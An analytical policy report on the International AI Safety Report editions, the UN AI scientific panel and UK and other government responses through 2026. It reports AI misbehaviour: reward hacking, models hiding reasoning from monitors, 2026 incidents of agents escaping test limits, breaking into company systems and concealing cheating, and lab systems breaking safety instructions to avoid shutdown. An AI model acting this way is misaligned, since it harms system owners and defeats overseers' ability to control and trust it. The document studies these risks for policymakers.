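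Models had also become better at reward hacking, which is finding shortcuts that earn a high score without doing what the test intended. Test scores could therefore understate a dangerous capability or exaggerate a useful one. Penalising this behaviour in training reduces it but may teach a model to avoid detection. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has the same weakness, according to the second Key Update, because a model that receives feedback on its reasoning may learn to leave out the suspicious parts.

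This is a problem for the Report's most confident statement about loss of control, that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The statement rests partly on tests, which the Report considers less reliable than a year earlier. Commercial use also supports it. Companies want agents that can finish long projects, and users notice when they fail, so models were probably not concealing a general ability to work alone for weeks. This argument is weaker for skills that nobody pays for, such as evading oversight, because users would have few chances to see them.

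More testing might still reduce the uncertainty, but the results may become harder to interpret as models improve. Governments now have to consider this when deciding whether to act or wait, because it would lower their chance of getting clear evidence in time.

### The wording in three editions

| | Interim report (May 2024) | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm | AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
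| Current systems | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | Experts agree that they cannot cause it; relevant capabilities have made "modest" advances | They show "early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable it |
| Expert disagreement | Some consider it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention | Some consider it implausible, some likely, and some a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention | Some consider it implausible; others consider it likely enough to "merit attention" because it could be so severe |

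The definition of loss of control has become stricter about recovery. A harmful AI agent that escaped for a month before engineers stopped it might have counted under the interim report's wording, but under the 2026 wording it would count only if stopping it were extremely costly. However, the executive summary of the 2026 Report keeps the earlier phrase about having no clear path to regaining control.

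Since 2024, the writers have reached the same conclusion about current systems three times, but their descriptions of the evidence have become steadily less reassuring.

The first two editions separated experts who considered loss of control likely from those who considered it improbable but worth preparing for. The 2026 Report combines the two groups into one that considers it likely enough to merit attention. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent could both accept that description. The broader description is arguably better for deciding whether to prepare at all, since both might support the same precautions, but it is worse for deciding how much to spend.

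The International AI Safety Report now explains the disagreement more clearly. It traces the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it, the same three conditions that organise the section.

### Numbers for timelines but not for loss of control

The 2026 Report gives percentages for an acceleration in AI progress, scores on a mathematics test and electricity use. It describes the likelihood of loss of control only in words, and still does not indicate how many experts hold each view.

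Treating the two subjects differently makes sense. Researchers can extend a trend in computing power or task length and check the forecast within a few years. Nobody has lost control of an AI system in the sense the Report describes, so there is no trend to extend. A survey percentage would also depend heavily on how the question was worded, as it did in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

But the pilot study had similar faults, and the 2026 Report presented its results with few caveats. The Report also left out the study's figures that were closer to the question of risk. METR had asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of global energy use in one year. None of them was loss of control as such. The experts' median probability for each event was over 18 percent, at least 36 times the superforecasters' median, which was under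 0.5 percent.

The gap remained when METR told both groups to assume that progress had become three or even ten times faster. The experts generally thought this would mean that AI would match human abilities in all areas and transform society. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

In 2024, Bengio attributed the disagreement about risk partly to differing timelines and partly to differing views on how well society will respond. The pilot suggests that the views on society's response may matter more. If that holds in a larger study, better forecasts of AI progress will not bring experts much closer to agreement on the danger. Governments would also need research on what happens after AI becomes highly capable, such as whether people could detect and stop a system that was evading control.

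If we define "extremely rapid" progress as METR's threefold acceleration, the forecasts give a probability for it, which the 2025 Report did not. But the 2026 Report gives no probability of loss of control, with or without such an acceleration. It describes the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous", and says that managing it could require substantial advance preparation.

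## The UN scientific panel and the events of 2026 that tested the reports

Bengio left human rights and fairness out of the 2026 Report partly because a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), would cover them. The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026, a month after the 2026 Report came out, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By the end of September it had published a general report on AI and a brief on an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. New measurements of AI capabilities that year also made it possible to check some of the International AI Safety Report's projections.

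### How the UN Panel came about

In 2023 the UN secretary-general created an advisory body on AI, which recommended a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss the panel's findings. Member states accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations over the details. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls these negotiations "arduous". The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025.

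The panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, along with shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports should be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members, from all five UN regional groups, to three-year terms, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

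The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, to combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The General Assembly appointed 40 experts instead, and the UN does not review or approve what they write.

Another proposal, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), was to run a broad UN process alongside a separate expert report on the risks of advanced AI. By 2026 governments had roughly this arrangement, except that the same scientist led both.

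### Legitimacy, speed and scope

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The UK, with the support of the governments at Bletchley Park | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
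| Who pays | The UK | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation |
| Subject | Since 2026, emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Time to first report | About six months | About four months from the first meeting |

The UN Panel has a stronger claim than the 2026 Report to speak to every country. All member states have a vote in the General Assembly, whereas only 29 countries had nominees on the Report's advisory panel, and the United States was not among them. Two American and two Chinese scientists sit on the UN Panel, but they serve in a personal capacity, so their membership does not mean that either government supports the findings. Governments approve the wording of an IPCC summary, but none has agreed to the wording of either AI report, so a minister who dislikes a passage can still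 disown it.

The UN Panel worked quickly. Its members produced their first report after one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online, and their first brief came out less than three months after the events it covers. They saved time partly by postponing consultation. The July report is "preliminary", and the UN Panel describes it as a foundation for wider discussion with outside experts. By contrast, companies, civil society groups and other reviewers commented on the 2025 Report before it was published.

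The UN Panel's wider scope also left less room for each subject. In under 60 pages, the July report covers health, farming, education, jobs, human rights, child safety and neglected languages, among other subjects. Loss of control gets one paragraph and a few shorter mentions, so a minister who wanted to follow the arguments about it would still have needed the 2026 Report.

### One scientist at the head of both

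Bengio has other official roles in AI besides his two chairs. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on his personal blog, that Bengio sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, chairs the group advising Canada's safety institute and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund awarded LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, up to £697,756 for a project he leads. The UK government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects receive money.

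Kahl objects that each institution checks only its own appointment or contract, so perhaps nobody considers how Bengio's roles affect one another. He does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing. British officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding Mila the £720,000 contract for the 2026 Report. When a member of the Lords asked whether they would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Kahl thinks the UN did better. It chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, examined their declared interests before nominating them, and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary.

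The larger problem for someone who reads both reports is that they are not independent. In the 2026 Report, a severe loss of control requires an AI system to have a capability, a tendency to misuse it and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. When the UN Panel published its brief in September, Bengio named almost the same three conditions. An official who found them in both places might think that two groups had reached the same view separately. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the interim report's advisory panel, is also on the UN Panel. But Bengio has less power on the UN Panel, because he shares the chair and the text needs the broad agreement of 40 people.

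Bengio also campaigns for particular policies. On 23 September 2026, two days after the brief came out, he called for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine and aviation, and to require liability insurance (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. He called the dangers "real and imminent", while the brief gives no estimate of when a severe loss of control might happen.

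Bengio had supported licensing since at least 2023, and he can hold opinions while chairing a panel that makes no recommendations. However, in the published text of the speech he never says whether he is speaking for himself or for the panel. Diplomats who received the brief on Monday and heard the speech on Wednesday could easily have taken the policies for the panel's conclusions.

### Evidence that may come too late

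The UN Panel's July report adopts the idea of the evidence dilemma, and the name, warning that by the time policymakers have the evidence for a decision it "might be too late" to make it. The members call the problem "serious but not insurmountable", and describe several ways to get evidence sooner:

- tests in which AI systems carry out realistic tasks, instead of answering fixed questions
- methods for examining what happens inside a model
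- monitoring of AI systems after release, with databases of incidents

The UN Panel pays more attention than the International AI Safety Report did to who can use the evidence. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Government experts mainly see the safety test results that developers choose to share. A hundred and eighteen countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Better research would do little for a government that has nobody to interpret it, so for many countries the evidence dilemma is partly about building up staff.

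António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took the findings as a reason for leaders to act together without delay, warning that "the cost of waiting is rising," according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is not grounding use, because he did not propose a law or funding and does not govern a country. But it would be awkward for a government to cite the same report as a reason to wait.

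### What the July report says about loss of control

The UN Panel is blunter than the International AI Safety Report had been. Its members write that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. There are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members also link the risk to the pace of AI progress. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up AI development, which could produce systems that are harder to control.

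The interim report, the 2025 Report and the 2026 Report all mention experts who consider loss of control implausible, but the UN Panel's sections on AI agents and on security do not. The Panel states only that its text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* points out that the General Assembly asked the panel to document disagreements as well as consensus, and that 40 experts from different fields and regions were bound to disagree. It also complains that the panel warns about developers' safety assessments but relies heavily on their evidence for its own claims about capabilities.

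The criticism is fair on loss of control. The phrase "some experts" was vague, but ministers could at least see from it that experts disagreed. Readers of the July report could not tell whether sceptics on the panel had changed their minds or lost the argument, or whether the panel had ever included any.

The July report is equally vague about timelines. It outlines short-, medium- and long-term paths for AI, ending with systems that improve themselves, but gives no years or probabilities for any of them.

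### The September brief

The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns an incident that took place between May and July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got past the limits meant to contain them and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. According to the brief's summary, no human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and earlier research.

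*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers two interpretations. The more obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. If that is all, engineers already know most of what to do. The more worrying one is that training may give agents unintended goals, and that agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. In that case, safeguards that work on today's agents may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

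The International AI Safety Report had acknowledged that most evidence about how AI systems tend to behave came from laboratory experiments, and the incident helped fill that gap. The agents at OpenAI were also in training and testing rather than ordinary use, but they entered real systems.

One incident does not show how common such behaviour is, but the panel describes it as "not an isolated observation". Other developers have reported similar cases. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during tests. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

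The panel returned to the older wording on the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Its brief says that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. The panel did not say how many experts hold each view, but it added a rule for interpreting the uncertainty that the International AI Safety Report had lacked. It did not predict a severe loss of control, and it did not treat the lack of a prediction as evidence that AI will stay controllable, so a minister who quotes the uncertainty as a reason for calm would be misusing the brief.

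### Whether anyone lost control

The UN Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The 2026 Report uses the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The incident does not meet the 2026 Report's definition, because people stopped the agents and nothing in the panel's account suggests that doing so was extremely costly. It also fails the 2025 Report's test, because there turned out to be a way to regain control.

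Whether the incident was a loss of control under the UN definition depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI's limits did not constrain the agents, which supports calling it one, but somebody did stop them. Stopping them once does not show that people could do so every time, so the incident arguably meets the definition for the period when the agents were outside their limits. The panel is more cautious, stating in its press release only that the main risk factors "came together".

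This difference will matter whenever someone claims that AI has or has not escaped human control. A developer can lose control for just an afternoon under the UN's definition, and we should expect this to happen again as companies deploy more agents. Loss of control has never happened under the 2026 Report's definition, and the first case might be a disaster. Governments need the UN's broader definition for early warnings and the Report's narrower one to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They would badly overestimate that chance if they counted every incident that meets the broader definition.

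The 2026 Report's statement that existing systems could not cause a loss of control therefore still holds as worded. It looks less secure than it did in February, because all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues listed were present to some degree within months.

### A misaligned model or a careless company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute that the incident was about AI escaping control. They argue that the technology did not fail. In their view, harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. They think the panel shifts the blame from the company to the model, and that corporate liability is already a sufficient ground for action without appeal to a disputed story about catastrophe.

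They also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also compares the agents' written reasoning to human psychology and describes agents as willing to make a "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that the written reasoning only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context. Their warning is useful because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision, but it doesn't change the fact that the agents entered other people's systems.

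Their account of the cause is also close to what the 2025 Report calls misalignment. A standard example is a badly chosen goal that encourages harmful shortcuts. The incident can be a case of both misalignment and corporate negligence.

The disagreement is about remedies. If careful engineering and the threat of lawsuits would have prevented the breach, governments can rely mostly on existing law. The UN Panel sees problems with relying on existing law, such as proving what caused the damage, deciding what counts as reasonable care and covering losses larger than any single firm could pay. It also doubts careful engineering will be enough for more capable agents. More incidents would help settle the question, especially if agents broke out of systems that independent experts had judged to be well secured.

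### The projections against late 2026

The International AI Safety Report's writers made several projections that events have begun to test.

| Measure | Projection or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | About 7 months, if the trend since 2019 continued | About 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) |
| Task length at 50 percent success, November 2026 | About 7 hours, on the same trend | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |
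| Score on FrontierMath | Even chance of 55 percent by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030 | 88 percent in 2026 (UN Panel) |
| Largest training run at the end of 2026 | 40 to 100 times 2023's largest (interim report); about 100 times (2025 Report) | Not yet clear |

METR published its latest time-horizon results on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have been about seven hours by November 2026. The best public models reached 27 hours instead.

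METR's tasks are still mostly about software, but it had to add harder ones with checkable answers, so the earlier and later results are not exactly comparable. Still, the new result is nearly four times the trend, which is probably too large a gap for the change of tasks to explain. The 2026 Report also projected that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, but at an 80 percent success rate. METR's 27-hour figure cannot test that projection because it is for a lower success rate, and the tasks models can complete 80 percent of the time are much shorter.

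Estimates of the doubling time fell throughout the year. In February, the 2026 Report used a doubling time of seven months. In July, the UN Panel published a chart, adapted from Epoch AI, in which the time horizon had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. METR's figure in November was about a month shorter than that.

On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early. The forecast was for the test's undergraduate-level problems, while the UN Panel's figure covers the test's first three difficulty levels. The two sets of problems may therefore differ, but it would be strange if models did worse on the undergraduate problems than on all three levels together.

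The interim report's most precise projection was for training compute, and it may turn out to be the hardest to verify. Nobody can properly check it yet, because the year is not over and leading developers often do not disclose how much computing power they use. According to the 2025 Report, outside estimates for their models may be wrong by a factor of five. If the estimates for GPT-4 and for the largest training run of 2026 were both wrong by that much in opposite directions, a true hundredfold increase could look like a fourfold or a 2,500-fold one.

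Spending gives a rough idea of how much training runs could have grown. According to the UN Panel, capital expenditure by the largest cloud computing companies rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026. If the price performance of chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, as it had before the interim report, that money bought about 11 times as much computing power as in 2023. A training run 100 times larger than in 2023 would then need about nine times as large a share of the new hardware, or much more time. The spending shows that investors kept paying, which was the main condition attached to the projections. Developers might have managed a run that large by concentrating their chips on one model, but spending alone cannot confirm it.

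### Which side the results favour

AI progress had accelerated by late 2026, which favours the experts who expected rapid improvement to continue. Those consulted for the interim report who thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome have been wrong so far.

Two measures suggest that AI capabilities are now improving nearly twice as fast as before. The time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, down from seven. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one scale, rose by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a threefold acceleration in effective compute. Neither measure tracks effective compute directly, but a twofold acceleration is a large step towards a threefold one.

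If the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month by about September 2027. In the OECD's scenario of continued progress, AI can do many month-long tasks in 2030. Progress may slow, and most jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but the scenario in which progress stalls at tasks of a few hours is already out of date for software.

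This weakens the 2025 Report's reassurance that AI was unlikely to gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years unless progress was "extremely rapid". Without a definition of "extremely rapid", we cannot say whether progress in 2026 was fast enough to qualify, but a government that assumed slower progress should reconsider that assumption.

Sceptics have a better case on AI's effects on society. The UN Panel reports that AI still has trouble with reliability, accuracy and projects with many steps. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, although young Americans in the most exposed occupations have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15 percent. A large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters found that most of their disagreement about the economy remained even when they all assumed the same rate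 of AI progress. They disagreed far more about how the labour market would absorb AI than about whether AI would advance. The pilot study had found something similar for extreme events, so faster progress settles only part of the debate.

### What happens to the report series

As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement of a third full report, a further Key Update or a new home for the secretariat. The UK's AI Security Institute hosted the secretariat for the 2026 Report, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, and the UK had promised to keep providing it until the participants found a long-term host. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no sign of a renewal. In February, Bengio had pledged to keep supporting independent assessments of this kind, according to Digital Watch's summary of a session at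 the summit in India, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

Each edition so far has come out shortly before an AI summit. The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), so a third full report would probably appear in the first half of that year. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Governments might then receive the two reports within weeks of each other.

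The UN Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, so the division of labour that Bengio described in February 2026 has already broken down. The brief also responded to a new development between annual reports, which was the purpose of the Key Updates.

There is still a case for a separate report. The 2026 Report had a writing group of more than 30 people and enough space to explain the evidence on each risk. The UN Panel's members have other jobs, and only three people help them edit and draft. A second report with a different chair would also give governments a more independent check on the first. If the UK stops paying and no other funder replaces it, governments will lose the more detailed of the two.

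If both series continue, officials who want to postpone a decision will nearly always have another report to wait for. The UN Panel's warning about late evidence is an argument against waiting.

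## Government spending and law since January 2025 and the reports' part in them

Between January 2025 and December 2026, no government is known to have cited the report's findings as its reason for spending money or passing a law (grounding use), although a few decisions came close. Nor is any government known to have cited the report's uncertainty, or a coming edition, as a reason to wait (deferring use).

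The table labels every direct citation "praise only" if no funding or law was based on it, including some citations that did more than praise the report.

| Decision | Date | Amount | Report cited? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK renames its safety institute | February 2025 | – | Yes, on risks from AI models themselves | Praise only |
| Paris summit declaration | February 2025 | – | No | None |
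| Singapore Consensus on research priorities | May 2025 | – | Yes, as its starting point | Praise only |
| UK spending review funds the institute | June 2025 | £240m | None known | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | – | None known | None |
| UK alignment research grants | 2025 | Up to £15m | None known | None |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | – | Only indirectly | None |
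| Australia creates a safety institute | November 2025 | A$29.9m | Only as work Australians contributed to | Praise only |
| India summit declaration | February 2026 | – | None known | None |
| UK keeps postponing its AI bill | 2025–2026 | – | None known | None |
| UK Budget gives the institute more | October 2026 | £120m | None known | None |
| UK prime minister proposes global guardrails | November 2026 | – | No; he cited a letter from the institute | None |

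### The UK institute's name and money

On 29 January 2025, the day the 2025 Report came out, Peter Kyle sent a copy to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) described the report as a "scientific evidence base for policymakers globally" but did not announce anything based on it.

On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to the same chair to explain why he had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle made more use of the 2025 Report than he had four weeks earlier, citing its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He admitted that nobody knew the full extent of these risks, but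 wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

This is the clearest known case of a minister using the report as a reason to act. Kyle treated uncertainty as grounds for more research, much as the interim report was meant to encourage governments to do. But he cited the report only as a reason to keep longer-term risks within the institute's work, and gave other reasons for changing its name. His letter also provided no funding, so the case fails the test for grounding use.

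In the June 2025 spending review, the institute received £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan, an independent report commissioned by ministers, recommended that they continue to support and expand the institute. Ministers accepted this recommendation on 13 January 2025, according to a House of Lords Library briefing, 16 days before the 2025 Report came out. The interim report had come out eight months earlier, so the dates do not rule out its influence, but ministers already had the plan's published recommendation to follow. The UK government listed the same figure when it divided up its research budget in October 2025, presumably referring to the same money.

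In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong, a government whip, defended the grants of up to £15 million from the institute's Alignment Project. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he acknowledged "considerable debate" about when AI might reach human level and said some experts thought it could happen by 2030. He argued that without a shared scientific understanding, governments risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". This described the report's evidence dilemma without using the term, and Leong did not mention the report, although the next edition was less than four weeks away.

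The next big increase came in October 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. His chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute another £120 million, half as much again as it had received in the spending review. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers said the money would keep the UK at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. They also wanted to build "a shared scientific understanding", a phrase close to the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. They expected to do this by testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, and did not mention the report in the passage on AI security.

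The institute's share was a small part of the package. Healey also promised £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the total for AI safety and British technology companies at over £700 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement in the context of that year's security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

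### The prime minister's sources

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always stay in control of AI. He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks they know of, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

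In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham named the AI Security Institute, the leaders of AI companies and the leaders of other countries as his sources for this. He also said that victims had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined. He did not name the report or the UN Panel.

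He quoted instead from a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain".

The institute's staff gave one judgement of their own about where AI was heading and stated how unsure they were, which the report's writers have never done. On loss of control, every edition of the report sets out what "some experts" and others think. A prime minister can act on "we believe" far more easily than on a list of opposing views. The institute also has its own test results and can brief ministers the same day, while the latest edition of the report was almost ten months old.

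Despite the uncertainty, Burnham announced a cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign, but no new money for safety research and no bill to regulate AI developers.

### The AI bill that ministers kept postponing

Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 it had not introduced such a bill. The House of Lords Library traced the delays up to the end of 2025, and ministers' statements cover the period since then.

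| Date | What ministers said or planned |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | They would consult on a law and put the institute on a statutory footing |
| March 2025 | They were still refining their proposals |
| June 2025 | They would replace a short bill with a more comprehensive one in the next session, according to The Guardian |
| December 2025 | They would look at specific areas, rather than a "big all-encompassing bill" |
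| January 2026 | They needed more evidence on what to regulate |
| July 2026 | They would bring forward a bill on regulation for growth |
| September 2026 | They had the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" |
| October 2026 | They would legislate "wherever necessary" |

The plans changed several times, but ministers' main argument changed little in late 2025 and early 2026. They said AI has so many uses that existing regulators should deal with most of it at the point of use, for example when a bank uses it to decide on a loan. In the January debate, Lord Leong added that a single bill "may miss something" and that the government needed evidence from academics, companies and others before deciding what to regulate.

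Leong was waiting for evidence, but he did not attribute the gaps to the report or ask peers to wait for the new edition, which was close to publication. His position therefore met only half the requirements for deferring use. When asked about superintelligence later that month, the government called it a subject of "ongoing debate", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), and pointed to the work of its own institute.

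Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not mention the report when MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, two weeks after the second Key Update was published. In his reply, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) reproduces, he praised the institute for testing more than 30 models and declined to give a date for a bill because "the Government do not speculate on legislation". He praised the 2026 Report in its foreword, published less than two months later.

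Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who opened the debate, did not use the report either. He wanted a law urgently, and he quoted Bengio's remark that if we build AI that is smarter than us and competes with us, "we're basically cooked" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who put the existential threat at more than 50 percent, and Stuart Russell. All three had worked on the report. The report had no vivid sentence or number on loss of control that a campaigner could use, so its contributors' own statements were more useful to Mohamed.

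A minister who wanted to delay legislation could have used the report equally well, by quoting the passage about experts who find loss of control implausible. Perhaps nobody did because a government can put off a bill without a scientific excuse, just by not giving a date.

By the autumn of 2026, the argument was about actual events. On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan to ask about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Replying to a different committee later that month, Narayan promised only to keep every option open (Narayan, 2026). He went further in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), comparing AI to the factories of the Industrial Revolution, where early laws to protect children achieved little until the government created inspectors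 in 1833. He argued that a state needs experts as well as laws, which is another argument for the institute.

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's protections in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a statutory power to examine models and a power to stop dangerous ones. They wrote that recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments had damaged trust in AI. The commentator Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that events had strengthened the case for Labour's original promise. He thought the promise was sensible in 2024 but relied heavily on capabilities that were hypothetical then and had since become real.

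### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

UK officials had presented the 2025 Report as preparation for the AI Action Summit in Paris, which began 12 days after the report came out. The signatories of the Paris declaration commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reaffirmed their support for a UN scientific panel that did not yet exist, but they did not mention the report.

The United States and the UK declined to sign the declaration, the main text of the summit for which the report was written, even though the UK had paid for the report. The declaration dealt mostly with inclusivity and sustainability, according to the House of Lords Library. Kyle told MPs that the UK had concerns about national security and global governance. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, found these concerns unclear. She said the refusal to sign and the lack of an AI bill together suggested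 "an apparent watering down" of the UK's earlier position, according to the law firm Wiggin. Neither Kyle's explanation nor Onwurah's criticism relied on anything in the report.

The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report said the 2026 Report was also meant to inform the New Delhi summit that February. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, though the United States had refused to back the report. The declaration relies on voluntary initiatives, and no government is known to have tied a budget or a law to the report's contribution to the summit. Declarations that so many countries will sign rarely commit any of them to much, so summits were probably a poor place to look for governments basing spending or laws on the report.

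### Australia and Canada

Australia announced a safety institute on 25 November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million, according to Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025). The Australian Computer Society's publication, ACS, reported that the institute would monitor risks, help regulators and advise on where laws needed updating.

Ayres, the industry minister, told journalists that the institute was "a commitment that Australia signed up to" in Seoul in May 2024, although the leaders there had set no deadline or amount. Unlike the report, the Seoul commitment was something the government had signed and could cite as its own. Canadian ministers had relied on the Bletchley Declaration in the same way in 2024.

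The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering also claimed credit. In *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), it welcomed the institute as a recommendation of its own investment blueprint, published the week before. A national institute takes more than a week to design, so the blueprint can hardly have been the cause.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions the report on its page about the institute, but as an example of international work to which Australian experts contributed, not as a reason for spending the A$29.9 million. A 2026 speech by the assistant minister, Charlton, was closer to the report's content. He wanted governments to get ahead of AI systems that cheat and deceive while such behaviour was "still confined to the testing lab". The 2026 Report describes many such tests, but so do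 the companies' own publications.

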